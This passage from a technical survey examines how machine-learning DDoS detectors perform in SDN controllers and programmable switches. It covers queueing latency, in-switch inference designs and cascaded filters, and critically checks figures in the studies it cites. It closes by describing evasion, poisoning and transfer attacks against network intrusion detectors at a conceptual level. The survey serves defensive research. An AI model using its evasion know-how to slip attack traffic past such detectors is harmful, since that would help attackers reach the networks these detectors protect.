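Detection took 178 ms, although the model needs only 24 ms per flow. The measurement starts when the packet reaches the controller's network card, so it includes queueing time. The queue formula gives a mean delay of 178 ms for a model this fast at 36 to 39 new flows a second, depending on how much its service time varies. A few dozen new flows a second would therefore be enough to explain the extra delay at 64 nodes.

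Very little of the flood reached the model. The attackers sent 10,000 packets a second, and if the model had had to classify every one, the first second alone would have left almost four minutes of work in the queue. Most packets must have matched an existing rule or been dropped. IZTSDN blocks an attacked port for 120 seconds, which may explain much of this. The results therefore describe a controller under moderate load, and a flood that produced a new flow with every packet could be far worse.

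Processor use rose gradually during the flood, which began 60 seconds into the run and continued at a constant rate. Total use did not pass 90 per cent until 145 seconds, after which rule updates sometimes took more than 200 ms. The work per flow probably grew along with the queue, because a model with a backlog is already busy all the time, so a growing queue does not fully explain the slow rise. Memory use climbed from 320 to 440 MB over the same period, which Alayed and colleagues attribute to larger flow tables, connection records and buffers.

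### Errors in the scaling analysis

In the measurements by Alayed and colleagues, latency grew more slowly than the network over the full range. The network grew from 4 to 64 nodes, a factor of 16, while latency grew from 60.9 to 235.6 ms, a factor of 3.9. Latency therefore grew roughly as the square root of the number of nodes. The paper describes this growth as "super-linear", which would mean that latency grew faster than the network.

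They also fitted a formula to the data, latency = 12.4 × *n*^1.58, where *n* is the number of nodes. It gives about 8,900 ms for 64 nodes, nearly 38 times the measured value, and 111 ms for four nodes, almost double the measured value. The confusion may come from their definition of super-linear growth, which includes any latency more than twice the four-node value, however many nodes the network has. Latency may well have climbed steeply near the top of the range, as it does in any queue close to saturation, but the formula is no basis for predicting latency in a larger network.

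Several other figures conflict:

- The formula for throughput gives 52 per cent of the original level at 64 nodes, but the reported measurement is 62 per cent.
- Under attack, the mean is 235 ms, the median 142 ms and the standard deviation 38 ms. In any set of numbers, the mean and median lie within one standard deviation of each other, so these three cannot describe the same sample.
- With 1,000 measurements and that standard deviation, the 95 per cent confidence interval should be about ±2.4 ms, not ±11 ms.

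The comparison with DeepIDS is unreliable too. Alayed and colleagues report a latency overhead of 7 per cent for DeepIDS in tests of up to 64 switches, whereas Tang and colleagues measured 2.6 to 4 per cent at 256 switches. Alayed and colleagues also say that DeepIDS was tested on CICIDS2017 and that its processor use was not reported, but Tang and colleagues used NSL-KDD and did report processor use. The accuracy of 88 per cent and median latency of 58 ms that Alayed and colleagues list for DeepIDS do not appear in its published results. They calculate an "efficiency score" from these numbers and conclude that IZTSDN is more efficient in normal operation, even though its score is lower, 1.20 against 1.52.

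None of this invalidates the basic observations. Close to saturation, one would expect a 24 ms blocking call to cause delays of a few hundred milliseconds.

### Attention, TensorFlow, Python and placement

Alayed and colleagues blame the slow inference on both the model and its software. They argue that attention accounts for most of the arithmetic, and that Python, the machine-learning library TensorFlow and Ryu's single thread slow it down. They did not time these factors separately.

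The layer sizes allow a rough estimate of attention's share of the arithmetic. If the convolutional and pooling layers turn the 32 features into 16 positions of 32 values each, comparing the positions and averaging their values takes about 16,000 multiplications, and calculating the queries, keys and values takes another 49,000. The LSTM encoder, with 64 hidden units, takes about 390,000, and the decoder adds more. On these assumptions, attention accounts for less than 15 per cent of the total.

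The total number of multiplications is also small enough that a processor core performing a billion per second would finish in about a millisecond, so most of the 24 ms probably comes from software overhead. In the mode used here, TensorFlow launches each small operation separately from Python, and an LSTM consists of many small operations that must run in order. If this estimate is right, reducing the computation in attention would barely help, but batching could help a great deal.

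The model's placement determines whether the rest of Ryu has to wait for the 24 ms, but does not change that time. Alayed and colleagues expect moving the model to a service with a graphics processor to reduce latency by 60 to 70 per cent, and splitting up the whole system to give three to five times the capacity. Both are untested estimates based on other systems.

### Why the two results differ

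| | DeepIDS | IZTSDN |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | POX | Ryu |
| Model | Plain network with 82 parameters, or small GRU | Convolution, attention and LSTM |
| When it runs | Once a second, on flow statistics | During packet-in handling |
| Load | Cbench packet-ins, no attack | Normal traffic and floods |
| Time per verdict | 0.04–0.18 ms, in batches | 24 ms, one at a time |

The systems differ most in time per classification. CALSeq2Seq takes at least 130 times as long as either DeepIDS model, partly because it is larger and partly because it classifies flows one at a time. It would still be too slow in a polling design. If each poll returned 1,000 flows, CALSeq2Seq would need 24 seconds to classify one second's statistics.

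A blocking call is not necessarily slow. If a single call were as efficient as a batch, the plain network in DeepIDS would add only 0.036 ms to the 0.2 ms that POX spends on each packet-in. In practice, the overhead of calling a machine-learning library for one record could easily exceed both figures. These are calculations, because neither study tried its model in the other position.

Load explains the remaining difference between the two results. IZTSDN's model received new flows nearly as fast as it could handle them, so flows waited 178 ms for a result even though inference took 24 ms. DeepIDS may have had almost nothing to classify. Its result supports using a very small polling detector on a lightly loaded network, but it is not evidence about transformers or about floods that fill the flow tables.

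### A pure transformer beside Ryu

Pereira, Farias and colleagues (2026), in *Detecção de Ataques DDoS em Tempo de Execução baseado em Modelo Transformer*, tested a small transformer with no recurrent or convolutional layers. Their emulated network had five switches and 50 hosts, managed by a Ryu controller. A switch port sent a copy of the traffic to the detector, which ran on a laptop with a graphics processor, so no packet had to wait to be classified.

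The detector collects packets for five seconds and divides them into chunks of 120. It stops at the first chunk that looks malicious, and otherwise continues to the end of the window. The time it takes therefore depends on how many chunks it processes at once and whether there is an attack.

| Chunks processed at once | Benign window | Window with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 ms | 7 ms |
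| 50 | 160 ms | 35 ms |
| 372 (a whole window) | 150 ms | 150 ms |

Pereira and colleagues recommend processing 50 chunks at a time and emphasise the 35 ms result. That time includes preparing the data but not the five-second collection period, which adds an average wait of 2.5 seconds. The network administrator then decides how to respond, as the system does not block attacks automatically.

The throughput is more impressive, as the detector processes a full benign window of about 45,000 packets in 160 ms, about 30 times faster than the packets arrived. Pereira and colleagues cite an earlier transformer that took between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds to process one-second windows, which at the upper end is too slow for live traffic. A small model, large batches and a graphics processor can make a transformer fast enough for a network of this size. The study did not measure the load on Ryu, but copying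 traffic to a separate machine should add very little.

Pereira and colleagues report 99 per cent accuracy in the test with a TCP flood, but this figure needs caution because 97 per cent of the items were attacks. The detector flagged 4.9 per cent of the benign items in that test and 5.5 per cent in a test that combined TCP and UDP floods. Many of these errors probably occurred while benign and malicious traffic overlapped, because the researchers trained the model to flag a chunk if any of its 120 packets came from an attacker. That rule is suitable for raising an alarm, but a controller that blocked every address in a flagged chunk would cut off legitimate users.

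They also compared the detector with a larger transformer, which had three encoders and three decoders. The two took almost the same time per window, but only because the larger model wrongly flagged every benign window at its first chunk and then stopped. False alarms shorten the latency of a detector that stops early, so its timings mean little without the false-alarm rate on the same traffic.

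### The claim of 1 to 2 ms per flow

*Deep Learning-Driven Intrusion Detection and Defense Mechanisms* (Cheng, 2025) reports a much lower end-to-end latency of 1.2 ms per flow, measured in a simulation. Its model is a four-layer transformer with about 800,000 parameters that treats each feature of a flow as a token. Cheng connected the model to a simulated SDN controller, which blocked the flows the model flagged. The controller mistakenly blocked fewer than 100 of 10,000 benign flows.

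A transformer of this size could plausibly classify a flow in 1.2 ms on a graphics processor. The end-to-end claim is much harder to accept, because Cheng gives 1.1 to 1.3 ms for inference alone, which leaves no time for the packet-in, feature extraction or rule installation. In the experiment by Chakkour and colleagues, the median time from packet-in to flow-mod without any detector was 3.5 ms for Ryu and 0.35 ms for ONOS.

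The hardware is also unclear. Cheng measured inference on a graphics processor but reports about 800 flows a second "per CPU core" in the controller test, roughly the rate that 1.2 ms per flow would give. The paper does not name the controller either, so the 1.2 ms is best treated as an inference time on unspecified hardware. Several of the paper's references are unrelated to its subject, including one on fall detection for elderly people cited to support a claim about attacks on image classifiers.

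### The cost of preparing features

A controller has to collect and calculate features before any model can run. In *AnDO*, Ackerson and Chavula measured this step without a classifier, on an emulated network managed by ONOS. AnDO combines packet captures, protocol identification and data from the controller to produce 50 features per flow. Ten are specific to SDN, such as the priority and age of the matching flow rule.

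AnDO processed 25,684 flows in 64 minutes, or 6.69 a second. Ackerson and Chavula convert this into a processing time of 149 ms per flow, and elsewhere give a latency below 50 ms. The 149 ms is the duration of the test divided by the number of flows. The test replayed recorded traffic, so if the recording supplied only seven flows a second, 149 ms is the average time between flows in the replay rather than the time AnDO needs to process one.

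Processor time is a better guide. The main AnDO process used about 5 per cent of one core on average, or roughly 7 ms per flow, excluding the separate capture tools. The paper also reports an average of 9 per cent, which would nearly double the time per flow. Feature extraction could therefore take several times as much processor time as inference with a fast model.

Ackerson and Chavula also divide the 149 ms among the parts of AnDO, including 50 ms for reading flow records, 40 ms for calculating statistics and 30 ms for matching flows to ONOS rules. All the parts together add up to slightly more than 149 ms, and the table offsets the excess with a negative value for "runtime overhead". The figures look like estimates made by dividing up the total rather than separate measurements.

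AnDO captures traffic in ten-second batches and refreshes its data from ONOS every five seconds. The batching alone would add five seconds on average to a detector's delay.

Simpler features can need much less computation. *When Time Meets Space* (2026) describes a flood detector that needs no training. It compares entropy, a measure of how evenly traffic is spread over different values, with an adaptive threshold. Analysing a window of 400 packets took 3.95 ms, and processor use rose from 1 to about 12 per cent. These figures exclude packet capture and parsing, which are a large part of AnDO's work. Still, any transformer intended to detect floods should have to outperform a detector like this one on the same controller.

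### Multi-threaded and distributed controllers

POX and Ryu are the least suitable controllers for running a slow model. Alayed and colleagues acknowledge that IZTSDN's measured overhead is probably too high because they tested it on Ryu, and they recommend repeating the tests on ONOS and OpenDaylight. None of the testbeds discussed here runs a transformer inside POX or Ryu.

The closest evidence comes from the address-changing application that Chakkour and colleagues ran on Ryu, ONOS and OpenDaylight. When they added a stream of short connections, the slowest one per cent of rule installations took more than 20.9 ms on Ryu, compared with about 2 ms on the two Java controllers, ONOS and OpenDaylight. The longest on Ryu took 1,084 ms. The round-trip times from the same experiment are less trustworthy than these processing times. On ONOS and OpenDaylight, they were shorter than the controller's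 own processing time, which would be impossible if every test packet had needed a new rule.

The stalls caused some new connections to fail. When 250 connections opened at once amid other traffic, 3.2 per cent failed on Ryu, all during setup. In a quieter test, Ryu lost 3 of 2,500 sessions and the Java controllers lost none. Established connections survived on every controller. A slow detector in the packet-in handler would probably cause similar failures.

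A thread pool would not reduce the processor time each inference needs. With four cores fully devoted to inference, CALSeq2Seq could classify at most about 170 flows a second, and the controller would have no processor time left for anything else.

Spreading the work over several controllers is another option. *Proactive DDoS Detection and Mitigation in Decentralized Software-Defined Networking via Port-Level Monitoring* (2025) extends Ryu to run as several local controllers and uses a large language model, DeepSeek-v3, to detect floods from traffic measurements at switch ports. The paper mainly evaluates detection accuracy. Dividing a network this way reduces the number of flows each controller handles, but one local controller must still handle a flood aimed at its part of the network.

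More testbeds are appearing. Narayana, Krishna and colleagues (2026) combine a convolutional network with a transformer, train the combined model on InSDN and use it to block traffic through Ryu. Their abstract mentions real-time testing but gives no latency. *Autonomous Cyber Defense* notes that recent work focuses on detection in public datasets, and that few tools connect the classifier to automatic blocking on a controller. Even fewer studies measure the controller's own performance.

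### What emulation leaves out

Most of these experiments used Mininet, a program that emulates a whole network on one Linux machine. Each host gets an isolated network stack, and the switches are usually Open vSwitch software switches. The controller is real and exchanges real OpenFlow messages, so Mininet is good for finding blocking calls and programming errors, but its timings are less reliable.

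Emulated switches and hosts compete for the same processor. In the AnDO experiment, the single-core machine that emulated the network averaged 98 per cent processor use, and Ackerson and Chavula attribute most of this to the emulation. In the experiment by Chakkour and colleagues, all 19 switches shared one software forwarding engine. The number of flow rules peaked at 26,717 with ONOS and 10,829 with OpenDaylight, although both controllers ran the same logic. Chakkour and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly the host machine processed the test traffic. The IZTSDN testbed handled this competition better. It ran the controller on its own virtual machine, and the physical server's processor use never exceeded 20 per cent.

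Contention can make a detector look slower than it is, but leaving out network and hardware delays makes it look faster. In these tests, the controller and switches sit on the same machine or a few centimetres apart, whereas messages in a wide-area network may take tens of milliseconds each way. Open vSwitch keeps its rules in ordinary memory, while many hardware switches use a small specialised memory that fills up sooner and can be slow to update. The 3 to 15 ms that Alayed and colleagues measured for rule installation may therefore be too low for physical equipment, especially during a flood, when the controller is changing many rules at once.

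The test traffic is another weakness of these measurements. Tools such as iperf and hping3 generate steady streams and constant-rate floods, and the attack usually starts on schedule from hosts that do nothing else. Real users open connections in bursts, retry when a page fails to load and run applications whose traffic the model has never processed.

An overloaded testbed can distort the training data. Benlloch and colleagues collected 812,153 flow records through Ryu to train MLDAS, and found fewer short gaps between records during attacks than they expected. They suspect that the flood saturated the controller, which then recorded messages late. A model trained on such data may learn the timing of an overloaded controller, and might miss the same attack on a faster one, where the gaps would be different.

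## Prototypes that move inference out of the controller

Several prototypes take inference out of the controller. A model in a switch could classify packets as they pass and block a flow without a packet-in or flow-mod message. The model could also run on a chip beside the switch or on a separate server. A less drastic option is to shrink the model or give it fewer flows to classify.

### What a programmable switch can compute

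An ordinary OpenFlow switch cannot run a neural network. Most of the prototypes use Tofino, an Intel switch chip programmable in the P4 language. Each packet moves through a pipeline, a fixed series of stages. At each stage, the chip looks up some of the packet's fields in a table and carries out the simple action listed there.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pegasus* that the chip can add, subtract, shift and compare whole numbers, but it has no floating-point numbers, multiplication, division or exponentials. Neural networks consist mainly of multiplications by fractional weights. Stages and memory are also limited. A Tofino 2 pipeline has 20 stages, each with 10 Mb (1.25 megabytes) of fast memory called SRAM and 0.5 Mb of TCAM, a more expensive memory that can match patterns and ranges. The pipeline has no loops, so if a calculation needs more stages, the packet has to go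 through again, a process called recirculation.

Developers can build multiplication from shifts and additions, but one 8-bit multiplication takes four stages, according to *Quark* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). A Tofino 2 pipeline could therefore do only five in a row. CALSeq2Seq, the detector in the Ryu experiment, needs more than 400,000 multiplications per flow by the earlier estimate.

A table of precomputed answers avoids the arithmetic, but its size grows exponentially with the number of input bits. Two 8-bit inputs have 65,536 combinations, and a 21-bit input needs about two million entries, more than Tofino 2 can hold. Earlier systems therefore reduced the precision of the numbers, which loses information. N3IC cuts a small network's weights and values to single bits. BoS (Brain-on-Switch) keeps full precision inside a recurrent network but reduces its inputs and outputs to bits.

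### A neural network made of lookup tables

Pegasus replaces a network's arithmetic with three operations that a switch can perform:

1. Partition splits the input into short segments, such as pairs of numbers.
2. Map looks up a precomputed result for each segment.
3. SumReduce adds the results.

This works because a layer's weights stay fixed after training, so an ordinary computer can calculate each segment's contribution in advance, at full precision. The switch then only has to look up the results and add them.

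To keep the tables small, Pegasus groups similar segments and stores one answer per group. It finds the right group using a few threshold tests, like a decision tree. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the segment (3, 7) and the function 0.4*x* + 1. The second number is above 5 and the first is no more than 3, which places the segment in a group whose centre is (2, 7.5). The switch returns the stored answer for that centre, (1.8, 4), while the exact answer is (2.2, 3.8). A tree four levels deep needs at most 16 stored answers to cover all 65,536 possible pairs of 8-bit numbers.

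Pegasus learns the groups from the training traffic, then adjusts them to reduce the error in the model's output. This assumes that live traffic has the same distribution as the training traffic. On an unfamiliar network, more segments could fall far from any centre, and the approximation error would add to the usual loss of accuracy on unfamiliar traffic.

Pegasus also merges operations to save stages. In a plain network with two hidden layers, this reduces the number of lookups from seven to two. For larger models, it can keep only the final addition, so each segment passes through its own small model and the outputs are combined only at the end. This saves a lot of space but limits how the model can relate segments to one another, and relating them is the purpose of attention.

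Zhang and colleagues ran six models on a Tofino 2 switch: a plain network, a recurrent network, three convolutional networks and an autoencoder. They state that transformers do not fit, although they show how to break the exponentials and the normalising sum in attention into Map and SumReduce steps. But attention also multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the traffic, so neither is a fixed weight that can be built into a table.

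The largest convolutional network reached an average macro-F1 of 97.3 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues call accuracy. It beat a decision-tree system called Leo by 17 percentage points on average, BoS by 18 and N3IC by 23. N3IC ran in simulation because its largest model did not fit in the switch. Much of the convolutional network's lead came from its larger input. It read 60 bytes from each of eight packets, or 3,840 bits, while Leo and N3IC received 128 bits and BoS 18. A plain network in Pegasus beat Leo by only about 3 points when both used the same 128-bit features.

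Those scores are for identifying peer-to-peer programs, the working state of smart devices, and types of application inside encrypted tunnels, not for detecting attacks. The autoencoder was tested on attacks, and scored a random attack above a random benign item 89 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. However, the attacks came from different datasets than the benign traffic, so the autoencoder may partly have detected the change of dataset. The test also gives no false-alarm rate, which an operator would need before letting the switch block anything.

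The approximations lowered accuracy by about 1.1 points compared with the same models at full precision on a server, but the switch handled more than 600 times as much traffic as four data-centre graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the latency of a verdict.

### Recirculating packets to fit a larger model

Quark fits a convolutional network into the first-generation Tofino, which has only 12 stages. Zhang and colleagues pruned the network's least important channels, which cut its computation by 93 per cent, and stored each remaining number in 7 bits. Even so, only one small unit of the network fits in the pipeline at a time, so the packet carrying the calculation has to recirculate 102 times. An inference took 42.66 microseconds (µs) on average, and running 10,000 at once did not noticeably increase that time.

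On a two-class botnet dataset, the switch reached 97.3 per cent accuracy, which happens to equal the Pegasus figure. In a harder test, run on a server with benign traffic and three types of attack from CIC-IDS2017, the macro-F1 was only 0.71. Benign recall was 94.2 per cent, so the model labelled 5.8 per cent of benign flows as attacks. That is more than twice the transformer's 2.7 per cent on unseen conversations, which was already too high for automatic blocking.

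Quark classifies a flow from its first eight packets. Its 42.66 µs latency is measured from the start of inference, so it excludes the wait for those packets. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the wait is about 1,600 times as long as the inference. A packet-in flood that gives every packet a new address would never trigger the model, because no flow would reach eight packets.

In the compression experiments, pruning at rates up to 80 per cent lowered every measure by less than one percentage point. At 90 per cent, recall rose to 99.99 per cent while the other scores fell sharply, because the model flagged almost everything. An operator who checked only recall would have mistaken this for an improvement. Performance also dropped suddenly when numerical precision was reduced. The model worked well at 7 bits but much worse at 6, and at 5 bits its accuracy fell to 10.6 per cent.

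### A second chip beside the switch

*FENIX* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids these compromises with a board that combines a Tofino 2 switch chip with an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. The switch records packet lengths and the gaps between packets, then sends them to the FPGA, which runs a convolutional or recurrent neural network using 8-bit numbers. The FPGA returns the classification to the switch, which stores it and can limit or isolate the flow's later packets.

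Inference took 1.2 µs on average in hardware, and transmission over external links added 1 to 3 µs. For comparison, Gao and colleagues measured FlowLens, which collects features in the switch but classifies flows on an ordinary processor. Its transmission took 2.1 ms and its inference 1.5 ms.

An FPGA cannot process every packet that passes through a fast switch. In one example, the network carries a billion packets a second and the FPGA can process 75 million. FENIX therefore samples the packets, using rules that stop fast flows from crowding out slow ones. Until the FPGA has classified a flow, a small decision tree in the switch classifies its packets provisionally. This keeps traffic moving, but it means the weaker model classifies the first packets.

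FENIX has a clear advantage in speed, but its accuracy results are less convincing. Gao and colleagues report a packet-level macro-F1 of 0.907 for its convolutional network on malware traffic, well ahead of BoS at 0.814 and N3IC at 0.858. But the precision and recall they list for the 12 classes give an average of only about 0.82, which would put FENIX level with BoS and behind N3IC. The network recognised just 34 per cent of packets from one malware family, Geodo. When they scored whole flows instead, FlowLens, which uses boosted decision trees, reached 0.914, slightly above both FENIX models.

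The test equipment could not generate enough traffic to overload the board, so Gao and colleagues simulated larger networks. At the largest scale, with terabits of traffic a second, macro-F1 fell by about 13 per cent.

### Memory for each flow

A switch that classifies flows has to store data about each one, so storing more per flow reduces the number of flows it can follow. Parvez, Zulfiqar and colleagues (2025), in *SPLIDT*, measured this trade-off for decision trees on the first-generation Tofino. Earlier systems collect the same few features for the whole tree. SpliDT divides the tree into parts, collects only the features that the current part needs, then clears that memory and reuses it for the next part. A single recirculated packet triggers each move to a new part, and this extra traffic stayed below 0.1 per cent of the recirculation capacity.

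The table gives F1 scores on CIC-IDS2017 with ten classes. NetBeacon is another system that runs trees in the switch.

| Flows tracked at once | SpliDT | Leo | NetBeacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 500,000 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 1 million | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

With 100,000 flows, SpliDT scored far higher than Quark's 0.71 on the same dataset, despite having more classes to distinguish. The two studies prepared the data differently, so the comparison does not prove that trees are better, but it gives little reason to prefer a compressed neural network on this chip. The drop at a million flows matters more for security, because a flood can quickly create that many, and then the switch has to run the weaker model or leave some flows untracked.

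SpliDT also needs to know each flow's length in advance, because it divides the flow into equal windows. Some data-centre protocols put the length in the packet header, but ordinary TCP does not. Parvez and colleagues built their windows from recorded flows whose length they already knew, so SpliDT may score lower on live TCP traffic. They also warn that an attacker could falsify the length field.

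### Claims of attention inside a switch

The only one of these designs that claims to run attention inside a switch is the one described by Fu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*. They replace the usual weight exp(*q·k*/√*d*) with an approximation, *φ*(*q*)·*φ*(*k*), where *φ* converts each query or key into a new list of *m* numbers. The output for a query *q* becomes

*φ*(*q*)·*S* / *φ*(*q*)·*Z*, where *S* = Σ *φ*(*kⱼ*)*vⱼ*ᵀ and *Z* = Σ *φ*(*kⱼ*)

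*S* and *Z* are running totals that do not depend on the query. The switch can add each new packet's contribution and then discard the packet, so the work grows linearly with sequence length instead of quadratically.

However, the totals take up a lot of memory. With *m* = 256 and values of 64 numbers, *S* contains 16,384 numbers, which take up 32 kilobytes per flow at 16 bits each. Fu and colleagues put a typical budget at less than one kilobyte. Even if *S* could use all the SRAM in a Tofino 2 pipeline, only about 760 flows would fit.

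Fu and colleagues report that Chimera achieves a latency of 0.9 µs and an F1 score of 0.95 on the smart-device dataset, using 30 bits per flow. These figures conflict with the rest of the paper. Thirty bits cannot hold two 16-bit numbers, and every configuration in the sensitivity test needs at least twice the one-kilobyte budget. The scores for all eight comparison models match those in the Pegasus paper to four decimal places, which would be extremely unlikely if Fu and colleagues had rerun the tests. The testbed description does not name the switch. Chimera is best read as a proposal, and the claim that a transformer-style detector runs at full speed in a switch remains unproven.

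| System | Where the model runs | Type of model | Reported latency | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | Tofino 2 | Plain, recurrent and convolutional networks, autoencoder | Not measured | Hardware |
| Quark | Tofino 1 | Convolutional network | 42.66 µs | Hardware; CIC-IDS2017 on a server |
| FENIX | FPGA beside Tofino 2 | Convolutional and recurrent networks | 1.2 µs | Hardware; largest loads simulated |
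| SpliDT | Tofino 1 | Decision tree | Similar to Leo and NetBeacon | Hardware |
| Chimera | Unnamed switch | Approximate attention | 0.9 µs | Unclear |

### Updating the model and buying the switch

Moving a model into hardware can make it harder to replace when traffic changes. FENIX fixes the neural network's structure when developers generate the FPGA's circuits, so most structural changes require regenerating the circuits. Loading new weights is easier. If updates are slow or risky, operators will tend to leave an outdated model running.

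*Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification* (Zhu, Chen and Kim, 2025) presents ACORN, which installs a general program in the switches once and afterwards changes only the table entries. ACORN also spreads a model over several switches, which allows decision trees 32 levels deep with up to 60 features. It does not support neural networks. The model reads its input from specially formatted packets, so a detector would need another program to calculate the features and send them. Because the model is spread over several switches, a failed switch or a new route could prevent a packet from reaching part of the model.

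Tofino chips are no longer in production. Intel (2024) announced in August 2024 that it would discontinue both generations, with last orders on 30 October 2024 and last shipments on 28 February 2025. Its ordering page now lists a Tofino 2 chip as "Retired and discontinued". Anyone starting today would have to find leftover or second-hand equipment, which is reasonable for a laboratory but a poor choice for a network that needs spare parts for years.

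The designs could move to other hardware. Pegasus needs only comparisons, lookups and additions, and Gao and colleagues name Juniper's Trio and Broadcom's Trident as alternatives to Tofino. Trident 5 has a built-in neural engine for analysing traffic, though Parvez and colleagues describe it as rigid. Programmable network cards are another option, but they have tighter limits. On one AMD card, capacity fell from about 64,000 flows with four stored features to 40,000 with six. Each move would require new measurements, because the published accuracy and latency depend on a particular chip's memory and number of stages.

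### Separate servers and smaller models

A server with a graphics processor is much easier to buy and can run an ordinary transformer without adding load to the controller. The small transformer that ran on a laptop beside Ryu processed packets about 30 times faster than they arrived.

The extra delay is usually unimportant. FlowLens needed 3.6 ms for transmission and inference together, less than 1 per cent of the average wait for data with one-second polling. Microseconds matter when a packet is held until it is classified, or when traffic is so heavy that a server could examine only a sample. Parvez and colleagues cite heavy traffic as the reason to keep inference in the switch, since sampling lets some attacks pass unexamined.

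A separate service can fall behind or lose its connection to the network. The controller should put a time limit on each request and check regularly that the service still responds, because a broken link and a quiet network both produce no alarms.

Developers can also shrink the model and leave it where it is. Quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, reduced accuracy only slightly at 7 bits in Quark and, according to Gao and colleagues, at 8 bits in FENIX. Reducing every number to a single bit harms accuracy far more. A plain network in Pegasus beat N3IC, which does this, by 6 to 12 points at a similar size. But quantisation speeds up only the arithmetic, which probably accounts for little of CALSeq2Seq's 24 ms.

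Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The Mousika system uses it to produce decision trees that fit in a switch, and in principle the large model could be a transformer. The tree would run quickly, but it would also learn the transformer's mistakes. If the transformer's advantage came from processing 20 flows together, a tree that receives one flow at a time could not reproduce it.

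With early exit, a model stops computing as soon as its prediction is confident enough. SpliDT can label an easy flow after the first part of its tree, and a transformer could do the same after its first few layers. This reduces the average computation per flow but not the computation for difficult flows, so a burst of them can still saturate the detector.

### Sending only doubtful flows to a transformer

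Early exit can also span two models. A filter that needs little compute, such as a small decision tree, passes flows that are clearly benign, blocks those that are clearly attacks, and forwards the rest to a transformer. In BoS, the switch similarly sends hard cases to a larger model elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues disabled that feature when they compared BoS with Pegasus, so their results don't measure how well it works.

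Suppose 10,000 new flows arrive each second, of which 100 are attacks, and the filter sorts them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Passes | Blocks | Forwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks (100) | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Benign (9,900) | 9,593 | 10 | 297 |

The transformer receives 327 flows a second instead of 10,000. Moczkodan and Ragab's transformer could classify about 580 windows a second in batches on an A100. At one window per flow, 327 flows a second would use 56 per cent of one A100's capacity, and all 10,000 would require 18 A100s.

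If the transformer has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, it catches 28.5 of the 30 forwarded attacks on average and flags about 6 of the 297 benign flows. Together, the two models catch 88.5 per cent of attacks and raise 16 false alarms a second. The transformer alone would catch 95 per cent but raise 198 false alarms a second. The filter cuts the load by 97 per cent and false alarms by 92 per cent, but lowers recall by 6.5 percentage points.

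Even a perfect transformer could not raise recall above 90 per cent here, because it never receives the 10 attacks that the filter lets through. Actual recall would probably be lower than 88.5 per cent, since the forwarded flows are the difficult ones. If the transformer caught 80 per cent of the attacks among them, total recall would be 84 per cent.

Unfamiliar attacks lower the ceiling further, because the filter may classify them as benign with high confidence. XGBoost, a plausible choice of filter, caught only 40 per cent of attacks from unfamiliar families. The operator can compensate by forwarding more flows, but this quickly increases the load. In this example, forwarding another 3 per cent of benign flows would bring the total to 624 a second, more than the processor can handle.

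A flood can have the same effect. If it adds 1,000 flows a second and the filter marks 30 per cent of them as doubtful, the transformer receives 627 flows a second and its queue starts to grow. The controller could cap the number of forwarded flows and use the filter's best guess for the rest. This would keep the delay short, but the filter would then classify the hardest cases during an attack instead of the transformer.

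## Experiments with deliberate attacks on the detector

The attacks in most public datasets come from scripts that were not designed to deceive a classifier. A real attacker who expects a machine-learning detector can attack it with any of four aims.

| Aim | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Pass unnoticed (evasion) | Alters malicious traffic until the detector labels it benign |
| Corrupt training (poisoning) | Inserts or alters training records so that the model learns a mistake |
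| Exhaust the detector | Sends inputs that use up its computing time |
| Provoke blocking | Makes someone else's traffic look malicious |

An attacker may be able to achieve the last aim without fooling the detector. If the attacker launches an obvious attack using a victim's forged source address, a detector that works perfectly will flag the victim, and the damage depends on what the controller then blocks. The experiments below do not test this on a learned detector.

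Attackers differ in what they know about the detector. In a white-box attack, they know the model's structure and weights, so they can calculate which changes to an input would alter the verdict. In a black-box attack, they know neither, but they may be able to send test traffic and watch what the controller blocks. They can also train a substitute model on similar data, because inputs that fool the substitute may also fool the real detector. Researchers call this effect transfer. Attackers also differ in what they can change. An outsider controls only their own packets, a supplier of training data can alter records and labels, and a malicious application on the controller can alter the detector's inputs directly.

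### Altered features and working traffic

Most evasion experiments alter the feature vector, the list of numbers that the model receives. The methods come from research on image classifiers, where an attacker can change each pixel independently. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that network features depend on one another and have limits on their values, so results for images do not apply directly.

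An attack that changes the feature vector directly can produce a combination of values that no real flow has. For example, a flow with 10 packets over two seconds has a rate of five packets a second, but the attack might raise the rate to eight without changing the packet count or duration. Some features also depend on the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. The altered traffic must still work as an attack, and slowing a flood to hide it may weaken it.

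Success rates measured on feature vectors tend to overstate the threat from outsiders. *PLAA* (2026) argues that for malicious traffic, obeying protocol rules matters more than resembling the original. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps its changes within the rules for valid traffic and preserves the mathematical relationships among features. It also looks for a single change that works on many inputs, because calculating a new one for every flow would be too slow for live traffic. Even if a vector is valid, the packets that produce it may not carry out the attack. To find out, researchers have to send the packets, pass them through the flow meter and check their effect on the target.

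### Attacks that transfer between models

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested eight evasion methods on 15 models, using 6.3 million flow records from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several datasets. The attacker had full access to a small neural network, altered attack records until they fooled it, and then tried the same records on the other 14 models.

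Average recall fell from 87 per cent on clean data to 67 per cent on a test set that combined clean and altered attacks. Altered records made up 47 per cent of the attacks in that set, so readers can use each model's two recall scores to calculate the share of altered records it missed.

| Model | Recall, clean attacks | Recall, clean and altered attacks | Altered attacks missed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
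| Neural network used to create the attacks | 92% | 57% | 82% |
| Random forest | 97% | 65% | 71% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 74% | 52% |
| A second neural network | 91% | 80% | 32% |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 98% | 87% | 25% |

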